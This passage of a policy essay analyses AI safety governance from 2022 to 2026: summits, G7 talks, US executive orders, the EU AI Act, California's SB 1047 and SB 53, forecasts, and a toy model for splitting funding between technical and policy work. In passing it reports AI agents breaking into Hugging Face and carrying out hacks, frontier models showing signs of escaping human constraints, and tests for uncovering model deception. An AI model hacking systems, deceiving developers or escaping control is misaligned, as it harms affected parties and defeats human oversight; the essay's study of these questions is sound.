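| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy oppose strict EU rules on foundation models |
| May 2024 | Governments already call the Paris meeting the "AI Action Summit" |
| Summer 2024 | Preparatory groups begin to meet |
| September 2024 | Mario Draghi's report for the EU warns that Europe is falling behind economically |
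| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the presidential election |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Trump revokes Biden's order |
| 7 February 2025 | EU officials circulate the final statement |
| 11 February 2025 | Vance speaks |

France had chosen the new name at least five months before the American election and eight months before R1. *The AI Seoul Summit*, written by researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS soon after the Seoul meeting, reports that French officials already expected safety to be only one of five topics. It also quotes Macron describing a "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* reports that the working group they chaired for the summit had met for seven months, so it must have started around July 2024.

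So neither Trump nor DeepSeek can explain the agenda. R1 may have made the speeches more excited, but it came out only three weeks before the summit, which is too little time to arrange €109 billion of investment. Trump's election explains Vance's speech and probably the American refusal to sign, but not why the statement said so little about catastrophe, unless American diplomats had already weakened it in private. The Council of the European Union circulated the text to national governments in a note, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated four days before Vance spoke.

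Of the three, only Europe's worry about competitiveness came early enough to influence the summit's name. France had shown this worry in November 2023, when it reversed its position on the draft rules for foundation models. Draghi's report appeared too late to affect the name, but it made the worry respectable throughout the EU, which later delayed parts of the AI Act. The summit series had also begun to drift by itself when South Korea added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda at Seoul. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that this diluted what had made Bletchley unusual.

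If Kamala Harris had won the election, there would probably still have been an Action Summit with five themes, and the United States would probably have signed the statement. In May 2024, a forecaster could have learned more about the Paris summit from French industrial policy than from American opinion polls.

### New Delhi and Geneva

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first in the series held in a developing country, and the organisers concentrated on access, development and practical uses of AI. More than 80 countries endorsed the final declaration, which was voluntary and very general. This time the United States and Britain joined, along with China.

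The Trump administration signed without changing its position. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same summit that the United States completely rejected global governance of AI. The administration was evidently willing to sign a declaration that committed it to nothing and avoided language it disliked. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### Renewed concern outside the United States

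Whittlestone had advised people working on AI safety to write blueprints for regulation that was politically impossible at the time, so that they would be ready if officials became interested again. She thought a stunning new capability or a high-profile failure might revive that interest. Both occurred in 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos in April and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that summer.

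The G7 took up the subject under France's presidency. In a joint declaration of 29 May, the G7's digital ministers (2026) recognised that people might misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They mentioned "design flaws" but not loss of control, and promised a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks. The main dispute with the Americans had been over AI's energy use, according to Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026).

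By autumn some ministers wanted more international cooperation on AI. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about creating an organisation for AI safety (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 15 October Japan's finance minister announced that G7 finance ministries and central banks would rehearse their response to AI cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *G-7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyberattacks*).

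The digital ministers met again online on 20 October. Their French chair published a statement naming unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). According to the statement, the ministers discussed what developers could do to reduce risks at every stage, including before release. The statement also listed a high-level group on frontier models as an option.

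The G7 countries agreed on less than a Japanese news agency's report, *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*, suggested. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, later told the French Senate that she had wanted a group to test advanced models and share information about incidents, but that the United States would not agree to a common text. France therefore published only its own summary of the meeting. An anonymous White House official called the proposal vague and worried about bureaucracy, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*. France planned to try again in December.

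France changed its position while Macron remained president. In early 2025 his government hosted a summit that barely touched on catastrophic risk, and 20 months later it was asking the other G7 countries to test dangerous models together. The Bletchley summit had already produced a testing agreement that included all seven governments, so Le Hénanff was partly trying to restore an arrangement that France had once been part of.

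Official language also became stronger in China. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not set policy, and Chinese companies are still trying to catch up with American ones. But it is some evidence that Chinese leaders might at least be willing to discuss a slowdown, though American officials who oppose one usually argue that China would never agree to it.

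## What the six cases have in common and where they differ

Every government measure in the six cases had lost something within about two years, but none disappeared without a trace.

| Measure | Date | What undid or weakened it | Time taken | What remained in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction-risk statement | 30 May 2023 | Nobody withdrew it, but governments dropped the theme in Paris | 20 months | A subject that members of Congress now discuss openly |
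| Biden's executive order | 30 October 2023 | Trump revoked it | Under 15 months | The American institute, NIST's guidance, and the 10²⁶ threshold in state law |
| Bletchley declaration | 1 November 2023 | The Paris statement left out catastrophic harm | 15 months | The summit series and the International AI Safety Report |
| British and American AI safety institutes | November 2023 | Both governments renamed them, and Washington took closer control of its own | 15 months in Britain, 19 in the US | Both still test new models |
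| EU AI Act | In force 1 August 2024 | The Digital Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules | Almost 24 months | Binding duties for general-purpose models, with fines |
| SB 1047 | Passed 29 August 2024 | Newsom vetoed it | One month | Some of its requirements, in SB 53 |
| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | France itself asked the G7 to test dangerous models together | 20 months | Investment plans and the summit series |

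### Does legal form predict survival?

AI rules set by statute have lasted somewhat better than those set by executive order. Trump ended the reporting duty in Biden's order with one signature, while the EU's statutory duties for frontier developers still apply in full. California's SB 53 is also a statute. Since Newsom signed it, Congress has tried and failed to override state AI laws, and Trump has issued an executive order against them, but SB 53 remains law.

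The Omnibus even strengthened parts of the AI Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that describing the law as a postponement is incomplete, and Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* (2026) lists new powers for the AI Office, including on-site inspections. The most persuasive evidence comes from Raposo, who wanted the Act cut back and complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels had only bought itself time.

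But measures that are hard to undo are also hard to adopt. SB 1047 would have been the strictest American law on frontier models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it a month after California's legislature passed it. Anyone who looks only at the statutes that passed will overestimate how much protection a planner gets by trying to pass one.

New agencies did better than their legal position would suggest, as the policy researcher Anton Leicht had expected. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht 2024) argued that safety advocates had tried to push too much through the opening that ChatGPT gave them. Binding rules on dangers that have not yet appeared impose burdens immediately and bring benefits later, so they quickly attract opposition. An institute that tests models builds expertise and gives companies little to oppose. Leicht thought advocates should have spent more of their effort on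 funding the institutes and writing them into law.

Two years later this advice looks about half right. The British institute outlasted a change of government and grew. The American one also survived, but with much less independence. Leicht had warned that an institute founded alongside a contested policy would be vulnerable, and the American institute was closely tied to Biden's order. Survival is a weak measure of an agency's success if the public can no longer see its findings.

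Voluntary commitments are the easiest to adopt, and governments keep returning to them. In September 2026, Trump signed a two-page accord with company leaders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that under the accord, companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have a board committee oversee all of this. These terms are more specific than the promises made at Seoul, but a company that ignores them still breaks no law.

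Three of the six cases fit this comparison badly. No government could repeal the extinction statement, because private citizens wrote it. SB 1047 never became law. The Paris statement was part of the turn away from catastrophic risk, so undoing it meant returning to that subject. The other three, Bletchley, the executive order and the AI Act, differ in where they were made as well as in legal form. The EU needs agreement among many governments to change course, while the United States can replace its whole executive in a day. Some of the AI Act's durability may therefore come from how the EU makes decisions rather than from the Act being a statute.

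### Policy windows and punctuated equilibrium

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the idea of a policy window in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He divided policymaking into three streams, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain. In the problem stream, people come to see something as a matter for government. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before any politician wants them. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and the balance of power between parties. A window is a short chance to bring the three together.

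In 2023 the problem arose before most of the proposals were written. The EU was the exception, because the Commission's draft was two years old and legislators could add rules on general-purpose models to a bill they already expected to pass. Biden's staff had no such bill and had to rely on a law from 1950. In California a year later, Wiener had a finished proposal and large majorities in the legislature, but he lacked the governor's support.

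*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* makes a blunter version of Kingdon's argument, that most policy change outside the range of previously acceptable opinion happens because advocates exploit a crisis skilfully. Both accounts are easier to apply in hindsight than to test. An analyst can describe almost any new law as a meeting of Kingdon's three streams, and neither account predicts when the next window will open.

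In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policy stays much the same for long periods and then changes quickly. They called this punctuated equilibrium, a term they took from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who had argued something similar about species. They thought policy followed this pattern because politicians can attend to only a few subjects at once. Specialists run the rest and change little. When a subject suddenly attracts wide attention, newcomers bring different ideas, and an arrangement that lasted for decades can collapse. Then attention moves on and a new arrangement settles in.

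The sudden change in 2023 fits this theory well, but the theory also predicts a return to stability, and American policy on frontier models did not become stable. It moved towards regulation in October 2023, away from it in January 2025 and partly back in June 2026. Public opinion fits better, since concern about AI jumped after ChatGPT and then hardly changed for two years. The EU's rules on frontier models have also not changed since 2024. Perhaps stability returns only where change is difficult, and a president can change an executive order very easily.

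### What caused the swings

New AI capabilities seem to have been the main influence on when politicians paid attention. All six cases came after ChatGPT, which is only weak evidence because everything else in those years did too. Events in 2026 provide stronger evidence. Trump had opposed regulation for a year, but two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, he signed an order on testing frontier models. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Mythos had alarmed Washington and that more powerful models had prompted the White House to reverse course. The same president and party were in power throughout, so an election cannot explain the change.

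However, capabilities do not explain which way policy moves. Models improved throughout 2025 while Washington was loosening its rules. DeepSeek's R1 was also a new capability, but it made governments hurry because officials think about falling behind when a rival country releases a cheap model. They think about safety when a model breaks into computers.

The 2024 presidential election best explains why Biden's order was revoked and how the United States acted in Paris. Elections explain much less elsewhere. Newsom and Wiener belong to the same party. France, Germany and Italy turned against strict EU rules on foundation models in November 2023 without a change of government, and France chose the Paris agenda before Americans voted.

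An approaching election can matter too. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* connects the September 2026 accord with the coming midterms. Trump's officials had distrusted outside evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI. Trump endorsed outside audits anyway, at a time when more than seven in ten voters told Quinnipiac they preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails. OpenAI's agents had also carried out several widely reported hacks, so the election was probably not the only reason.

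Competition with China was constant throughout. The United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, before any of the six cases, and a constant pressure cannot by itself explain why policy moved in both directions. The Japan Times (2025) linked the change of tone in Paris to DeepSeek's success, but R1 came out too late to have shaped the agenda. The weight politicians give to China does vary. In late May 2026 Trump called off the signing of his testing order, saying he did not want a "blocker" on the American lead. In early June he signed a nearly identical text, although China had presumably not become less of a competitor.

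Lobbying helps explain that delay. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks campaigned overnight against the draft, which Sacks reportedly dismissed as something "doomers wanted". They won a postponement, and the final order gave the government less time to review models. Lobbyists got similar results elsewhere. European developers helped soften the rules on foundation models without stopping them, and SB 53 is a much weaker law than SB 1047.

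OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* summarises a stronger claim, that the industry's vision of prosperity from AI drowned out the warnings that year. This may be true of California, where lobbying could well have influenced the veto. But it doesn't explain the whole period well, because the industry lost the Senate vote on state laws 99–1 and the heads of three leading companies had signed the extinction statement.

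Advocates wrote that statement and sponsored SB 1047, so neither would have existed without them. Their influence on the other cases is harder to judge. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Its preliminary findings suggest that academics led the debate on AI while party politicians were fairly quiet, and it argues that the debate became more concerned with risk. So experts can shape a national debate before politicians join it, but opinion articles cannot show whether the experts changed any laws.

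A reasonable summary is that AI capabilities influenced the timing, elections often decided the direction in Washington, and lobbyists and advocates fought over the wording of policies. Six cases cannot establish this firmly. They all followed the same technological shock, and several involved the same people, so they are closer to one long episode than to six separate tests.

### Barnett and the "inattentive humanity"

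In November 2023, just after Biden's order and the Bletchley summit, Matthew Barnett argued that people worried about AI had misjudged politics. Barnett was then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. He wrote that many stories about AI catastrophe, including Hobbhahn's, assumed an "inattentive humanity", a society that fails to notice the danger or does little about it.

Barnett thought the assumption was left over from an older idea of how AI would arrive. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had described "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team finds a few deep insights and builds a program that rapidly makes itself far more intelligent. Nobody would regulate such a project, because there would be little to see until it was too late. Barnett instead expected AI to improve visibly over several years, which would give people time to study its failures and react,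 as they had with other technologies. He pointed out that governments had already responded to language models that had done little harm and barely affected the economy.

He concluded that substantial regulation was likely even if the safety community did nothing more, so its members should concentrate on making the rules good. He worried more about hasty laws than about a lack of laws. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which passed Congress with strong support from both parties. The law made it illegal to get around copy protection, and critics say this discouraged cryptography research.

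Barnett also made a prediction that others could check. He gave a 60 to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. A developer might have to

- test a model in a realistic simulation;
- question it after altering its weights, which Barnett compared to getting it drunk;
- use a second model as a lie detector.

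He chose deception because Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had said governments would not require tests that a deceptive model could not fool.

Three years later, Barnett looks right about attention. In Hobbhahn's story, the news moves on within a week of a deadly engineered outbreak. But the European Commission was still asking OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in months later, even though that break-in is not known to have hurt anyone. Schubert had predicted this kind of difference, because he thought harm from a new, poorly understood and rapidly improving technology would frighten people more than another oil spill.

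Barnett looks less right about regulation. He expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI improved, but American policy moved in the opposite direction for most of 2025. This began with the revocation of Biden's order, the first piece of evidence he had cited. Congress has still passed no law on catastrophic risk. California passed one, but it took a determined legislator and several advocacy groups almost two years, so it is not a good example of regulation happening by default.

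Barnett's estimate about deception covers another eight years. SB 53 requires companies to report some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but it does not require them to look for such cases. Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, were still optimistic in early 2026. Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* lists a question on rules for uncovering AI deception before 2035 at 82%. Several proposals now before Congress would require independent evaluation of frontier models, so Barnett's range still seems reasonable.

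His worry about hasty government action has also held up fairly well. Officials issued a directive against Fable 5, for example, and withdrew it within three weeks.

### How other forecasts did

Few people in 2022 made precise forecasts about AI regulation. In Hobbhahn's story, officials passed no foundational law in the 2020s, which proved wrong about Europe within two years but has so far been right about Congress. Steven Byrnes expected that regulation would not slow AI research, and so far it hasn't.

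Forecasting became more organised in 2023. That August, the forecasting site Metaculus published *Regulation of AI* (2023), a series of 42 questions about what governments, mainly the American one, might do. Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training*, which followed the pause letter, covered restrictions before 2025, such as permits or penalties. The answer was no, because Biden's order required companies to report large training runs but did not restrict them.

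Forecasters judged Congress well over short periods. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the consensus probability that a federal law would substantively regulate AI before 2026 was about 4% in May 2025 and 1% that December. The forecast on a similar question, Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*, was 5%, though only four people contributed. Both groups were right that a law was unlikely. Traders in a less active market, Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, did worse. In spring 2025 they gave a 34% chance to a law with safety requirements before 2026. They also rated such a law more likely to be in force before 2029 than before 2030, which cannot be right.

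It is usually safe to bet that Congress will not pass a particular law within a year, but forecasters had more trouble predicting what the White House would do. In early 2026 Manifold put the chance of a federal AI safety statute or executive order that year at 23%, and Trump signed his order in June. Whether a voluntary scheme centred on cybersecurity counts depends on the question's exact rules, but few traders seem to have expected anything like it. In August 2025 Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) recorded a 35% chance that the United States would mandate safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. That forecast is still open, and after the midterms 35% looks a little low.

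Commentators who announced the end of AI safety did worse than any of these forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (The Irish Times, 2024) that May 2024 would "be remembered as the month that the AI safety movement died". In *The death of the AI safety movement?* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he dated the movement's peak to the pause letter of March 2023. His evidence was a Senate working group's plan that emphasised research funding and the American lead over China. He was right that Congress would take that direction for a while. But California's legislature passed SB 1047 three months later, and by late 2026 the movement had far more supporters in Congress than when he wrote.

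After the Paris summit, more commentators concluded that international cooperation on AI safety was dead or in decline. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that the dream of Bletchley "seems to be dead". MacCarthy (2025) welcomed the change in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* warned that the window for international agreements was closing rapidly. There was some evidence that the change would last. Lawfare compared the G7's documents and found that the leaders' 2025 statement on AI contained much less about global risks than the previous year's texts.

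The pessimists have been right so far about binding international agreements. There are none, and in October 2026 the United States would not even accept a common G7 text on testing. But the broader claim that AI safety policy was dead proved wrong within two years. California and New York passed laws on frontier models, and the EU began to enforce its own. According to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. None of this had become federal law by December, but the number of people still working to pass legislation suggests that it remained possible.

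More cautious writers predicted better. MLex's *The AI show is still on the road* judged that the summits would continue but national competition had become their focus, which describes the New Delhi summit fairly well. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, allowed that "new Springs may be around the corner". In mid-2025 CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* suggested that international cooperation might become feasible only after serious incidents. The incidents came a year later, followed by proposals for cooperation but, so far, no agreement.

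Leicht made the most detailed forecast in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026). He expected deadlock until the midterms, then a brief window for legislation that would close as presidential candidates began campaigning around late 2027. Congress did stay deadlocked, but Leicht also expected little other policy action before November, and so missed both Trump's testing order and the export controls on Anthropic. The window he predicted may now be opening. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Lawmakers still disagree about what a bill should contain and whether it should override state laws.

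### Predicting movement and predicting direction

Barnett in 2023 and the obituary writers of 2025 expected opposite things, but they made a similar mistake. Each had just watched a few dramatic months and assumed politics would continue in the same direction. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, a group that wants to halt frontier AI development, may be making this mistake again. He told AP that once the "let it rip" position breaks, "it's going to break dramatically".

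Predicting that politics will move is much easier than predicting which way. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster had given a 40% chance to much stricter policy on AI within three years, a 40% chance to policy more hostile to safety rules, and a 20% chance to little change. In this invented example, the forecaster has no idea which way politics will move but is 80% sure that it will move substantially. Someone who averaged the three outcomes would predict little change, which is the least likely of them.

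In 2022 there were good reasons to expect AI politics to change. AI was improving quickly, the EU was negotiating a bill, and the United States would hold a presidential election in 2024. Particular reversals became predictable only later. From July 2024, when the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, the chance of repeal was roughly the chance that Trump would win. American AI policy will probably change again by 2029, when a new president takes office, but it is too early to say whether the rules will be stricter.

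## What a plan that held politics fixed got wrong and right

A planner in 2022 had to decide what to fund, whom to hire and what to say in public. The planner did not have to predict whether AI policy would become stricter or looser, because a mistake about politics mattered only if it led to a worse decision. This section considers a hypothetical foundation planner who, in the autumn of 2022, assumes that governments will go on treating AI as they did that year. Few real planners held politics fixed this strictly, and Karnofsky avoided several of the hypothetical planner's mistakes.

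### Five decisions

This planner would not have paid lawyers to draft AI safety laws, because no legislature wanted any. That was probably the most serious mistake. Biden's staff had no bill to adopt in 2023, and the Commerce Department then took more than ten months to propose a permanent reporting rule. A few lawyers working for a year could have had a draft ready. It would have needed changes as models improved, but making them would have been quicker than writing a new draft.

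A draft would not have helped everywhere, as the veto of SB 1047 shows. Drafts are most useful when officials already want to act and have nothing to adopt. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI law, applies the same idea to governments. It argues that instead of choosing between regulating now and doing nothing, they can prepare to regulate and so be ready for many different situations.

The planner would also have sent talented graduates to AI companies and research groups rather than into government. Karnofsky gave better advice when he told governments to hire people who could weigh caution against competition. Britain had to staff a testing institute within months, and the European AI Office is still short of evaluators. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, founded the AI safety training programme ML4Good. He reports that about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni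 now work in the field, some of them at the AI Office and the British institute. He has an interest in the programme's success, and some of those people would have found such jobs anyway. But training was fairly likely to stay useful even where politics turned hostile, because someone who learns to evaluate models for a government can also do it for a state, a company or a nonprofit.

The natural assumption in 2022 that only companies would test their own models was wrong within a year. The mistake did little harm, since a test for dangerous abilities works much the same whoever runs it. The plan's main failing was practical, since nobody had worked out how a government could test a model without holding a copy of it. That is why British officials began by asking for the weights. A short paper on access, written in 2022, might have saved them some time and goodwill.

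Voluntary commitments are harder to score. In July 2023 the Biden administration had the leaders of seven AI companies promise to follow a set of safety practices, as Lawfare recounts, and the Seoul commitments followed in 2024. Anyone who expected no laws and relied on such promises as the best protection available was disappointed when several companies broke the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. But anyone who dismissed the promises as publicity overlooked that they gave legislators a text companies had already accepted. California later required large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, and the EU's code of practice includes much the same commitments. A planner who expected politics to change would have spent less time collecting signatures and more on making the promises precise enough to become law.

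The last decision was how openly to talk about catastrophe. If governments are not going to act, public alarm has few benefits and several risks. Warnings about powerful AI also advertise it, and fear of superintelligence was one of the motives for founding OpenAI. According to Segerie, the field concluded in 2022 that people would do outreach badly and that it would backfire as a result. He thinks this view was reasonable at the time.

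The extinction statement is good evidence for speaking openly. Within months heads of government were quoting it, and it is hard to point to any harm it did. The habit of discretion lasted anyway. Segerie describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. The final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because the groups feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA considered it for two weeks and then declined to sign. The groups may have been right about how officials would react, but officials are unlikely to think of loss of control themselves if the people most worried about it leave it out.

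### Were government rules hard to remove?

Karnofsky wanted governments to wait partly because he thought they had great trouble dropping outdated rules. He was wrong about executive orders, as Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order showed, and closer to right about statutes such as the EU AI Act.

American state laws may be getting harder to undo too. At a panel in May 2026, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said of overriding them that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). Each new state law gives one more group of legislators something to defend. Jung was warning companies that want a single national rule, but his point is also a reason for supporters of state laws to pass them early.

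So the worry was partly sound, but legislators can deal with it without waiting, by writing rules that are easy to change. The European Commission can alter the AI Act's compute threshold without a new statute. Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026 went further. Its audit and transparency requirements and its freeze on the broadest state powers would all have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). But an expiry date removes good rules as easily as bad ones, and a company that dislikes a rule only has to block its renewal.

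Karnofsky also gave too little weight to the opposite danger, that a useful rule would disappear. That was understandable in 2022, because there were no useful rules to lose, but by 2025 this danger was the bigger problem in Washington.

### Did governments favour competition?

Karnofsky's second worry, that governments favoured the competition frame far too much, was his best political judgement. Trump's January 2025 order and Vance's Paris speech both confirmed it. When the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws, David Sacks complained that fifty sets of rules would "jeopardize America’s lead in the AI race", according to the Associated Press's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

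The same administration expanded the testing of frontier models, so competition did not push out caution entirely. But that testing dealt mostly with misuse and national security, which are easy to treat as part of a competition with China. Loss of control is harder to treat that way, because a country can lose control of its own AI even while it leads the competition.

*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), a companion text to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that many politicians who talked about a race may have been picturing a race to better chatbots. It cites an unnamed policy adviser who found in June 2025 that Congress mostly did not believe AI companies' claims to be working on superintelligence. If so, explaining the technology better could lead to more caution or to a more determined race. A president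 who learns that superintelligence is possible before learning that nobody knows how to control it could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

Karnofsky concluded that he should suggest little to governments for the time being. But if officials lean towards competition when left alone, a lack of cautious advice makes this worse. AI companies were going to talk to governments anyway. Segerie cites the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which counted 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. People who shared Karnofsky's worry therefore had a good reason to ask for meetings too.

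### What the planner got right

Companies still make most of the decisions that determine whether a frontier model is safe. They choose what to train, how long to test it, which safeguards to add and usually when to release it. Governments can now question companies, fine them in Europe, and occasionally intervene, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. No government tells companies how to align their models, and no government has the knowledge to do so.

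Technical work that companies could use was valuable whatever happened in politics, but getting companies to use it was difficult. Segerie quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, as saying that he once expected misalignment to require deep new insights. Shlegeris now thinks that about 40 measures, none of which seem very hard, would deal with much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or appetite for. He was apparently talking about systems near human level, not superintelligence. Even so, his view counts against a plan made up only of measures inside labs, because those measures don't help if companies are too busy to adopt them.

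The planner was also right not to rely on an international agency. Nothing like Karnofsky's IAIA exists, and none of the summits produced a binding agreement. A planner who had foreseen the excitement of 2023 and worked only toward a treaty would have done worse than one who ignored politics.

### Was "no government help" the worst case?

A government that stops other governments from helping can do more harm than one that does nothing. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that the White House's March 2026 proposal included the principle that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". States would have kept their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and their power to decide where data centres go.

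The distinction between developing AI and using it matters here. A state can address a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that harms children by regulating how companies use AI. Texas, a Republican state, bans the development of AI that encourages people to kill themselves, and a law professor told the Associated Press that a federal law along these lines could remove parts of the Texas code but not others. Misalignment arises during training, and a model can escape before anyone has sold it. States would have lost the power to regulate the stage where the dangers that concerned Karnofsky begin.

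A government can also rush companies, or take a safety decision away from a company that would have made a better one. Trump's officials did something like the latter when they kept new models from British testers. A planner preparing for the worst in 2022 should therefore have asked what to do if Washington became an opponent. One answer was to build support in several states and in both parties, so that no single election could remove it.

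By December 2026 most of this harm had been threatened but not done. House Republican leaders quickly endorsed the March proposal, but it needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Congress did not pass it. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn had helped defeat the earlier attempt in 2025. Broadband Breakfast reports that the attorneys general of 22 states and Washington, D.C., objected to Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. After the midterms, Democrats hold 30 governorships and have full control of six more states than before. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. There were worse cases than "no government help", but for frontier models they had done little lasting damage.

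### The defence from short timelines

A defender of the planner can reply that Karnofsky's nearcast asked what to do if transformative AI was about a year away. Elections and new products usually change politics much less in one year than in four. On this view, the events of 2025 don't test a nearcast from 2022, because its scenario would have been over by the end of 2023.

The defence is right about binding law, since Magma would have had fairly little new law to deal with in any single year. A frontier developer in the United States faced one new federal reporting duty in 2023 and no important new law in 2024. In 2025 that duty ended and SB 53 passed, but SB 53 did not take effect until the next year.

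Holding politics fixed does worse on everything else. Karnofsky wrote his main nearcasts in the second half of 2022. The next twelve months included the release of ChatGPT, the extinction statement and the creation of Britain's task force. The twelve months after that included Biden's order and the Bletchley summit. The twelve months before December 2026 included Mythos, the Fable 5 directive and an election in which AI was a major issue. Anyone who assumed at the start of any of these periods that officials would behave as they had the year before would have been wrong.

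The defence has a deeper problem, which is that political change depends partly on how close transformative AI is. If a company had good reason to think it could automate science within a year, its existing models would already be doing alarming things, and other people would notice. Trump reversed his policy on testing within two months of the announcement of Mythos. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, expects that political will "might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world". If Carlsmith is right, politics is least likely to stay fixed in the year before transformative AI. Short timelines leave less time for ordinary political change, but they make an emergency political response more likely.

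A planner could avoid this problem by assuming that nobody outside Magma knows what it has. That was easier to imagine in 2022, before hundreds of millions of people used the companies' products. A planner could also repeat the nearcast every year, as Karnofsky recommended. Anyone who did so would have added a testing institute and a reporting rule in late 2023, and a year later would have asked what would happen if Trump revoked the rule.

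### An illustration with invented numbers

The following example uses made-up numbers, not estimates, to show what determines how much ignoring policy could have hurt a safety plan.

Suppose a funder has 100 units of effort to divide between technical work, T, and policy preparation, P. Each has diminishing returns, so that the first few units achieve more than the last few. The funder wants to make this sum as large as possible:

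√T + k√P, where T + P = 100

Here k is the value of policy preparation compared with technical work:

k = (chance that a policy window opens) × (chance that the gain lasts) × (relative payoff if both happen)

The funder should move effort into policy until one more unit there adds as much value as one more unit of technical work. This happens when k/(2√P) = 1/(2√T), which gives P = k²T. The maximum value is 10√(1 + k²). A funder who puts all effort into technical work gets √100 = 10.

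| Chance of a window | Chance the gain lasts | Relative payoff | k | Best split, T/P | Loss if P = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 50/50 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 | 80/20 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.1 | 99/1 | 0.5% |

In the first row, an even split is worth √50 + √50, or about 14.1. Spending nothing on policy gives 10, which is 29% less. If the gain is half as likely to last, the best amount to spend on policy drops from 50 units to 20. Holding politics fixed means setting the chance of a window to zero, and how much value that mistake loses depends heavily on whether politicians later undo what the window made possible.

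Choosing the right split matters less than spending something on policy. A funder who picks 80/20 when 50/50 is best loses about 5%, and so does one who makes the opposite mistake. In the first row, moving 5 units into policy cuts the loss from 29% to 15%.

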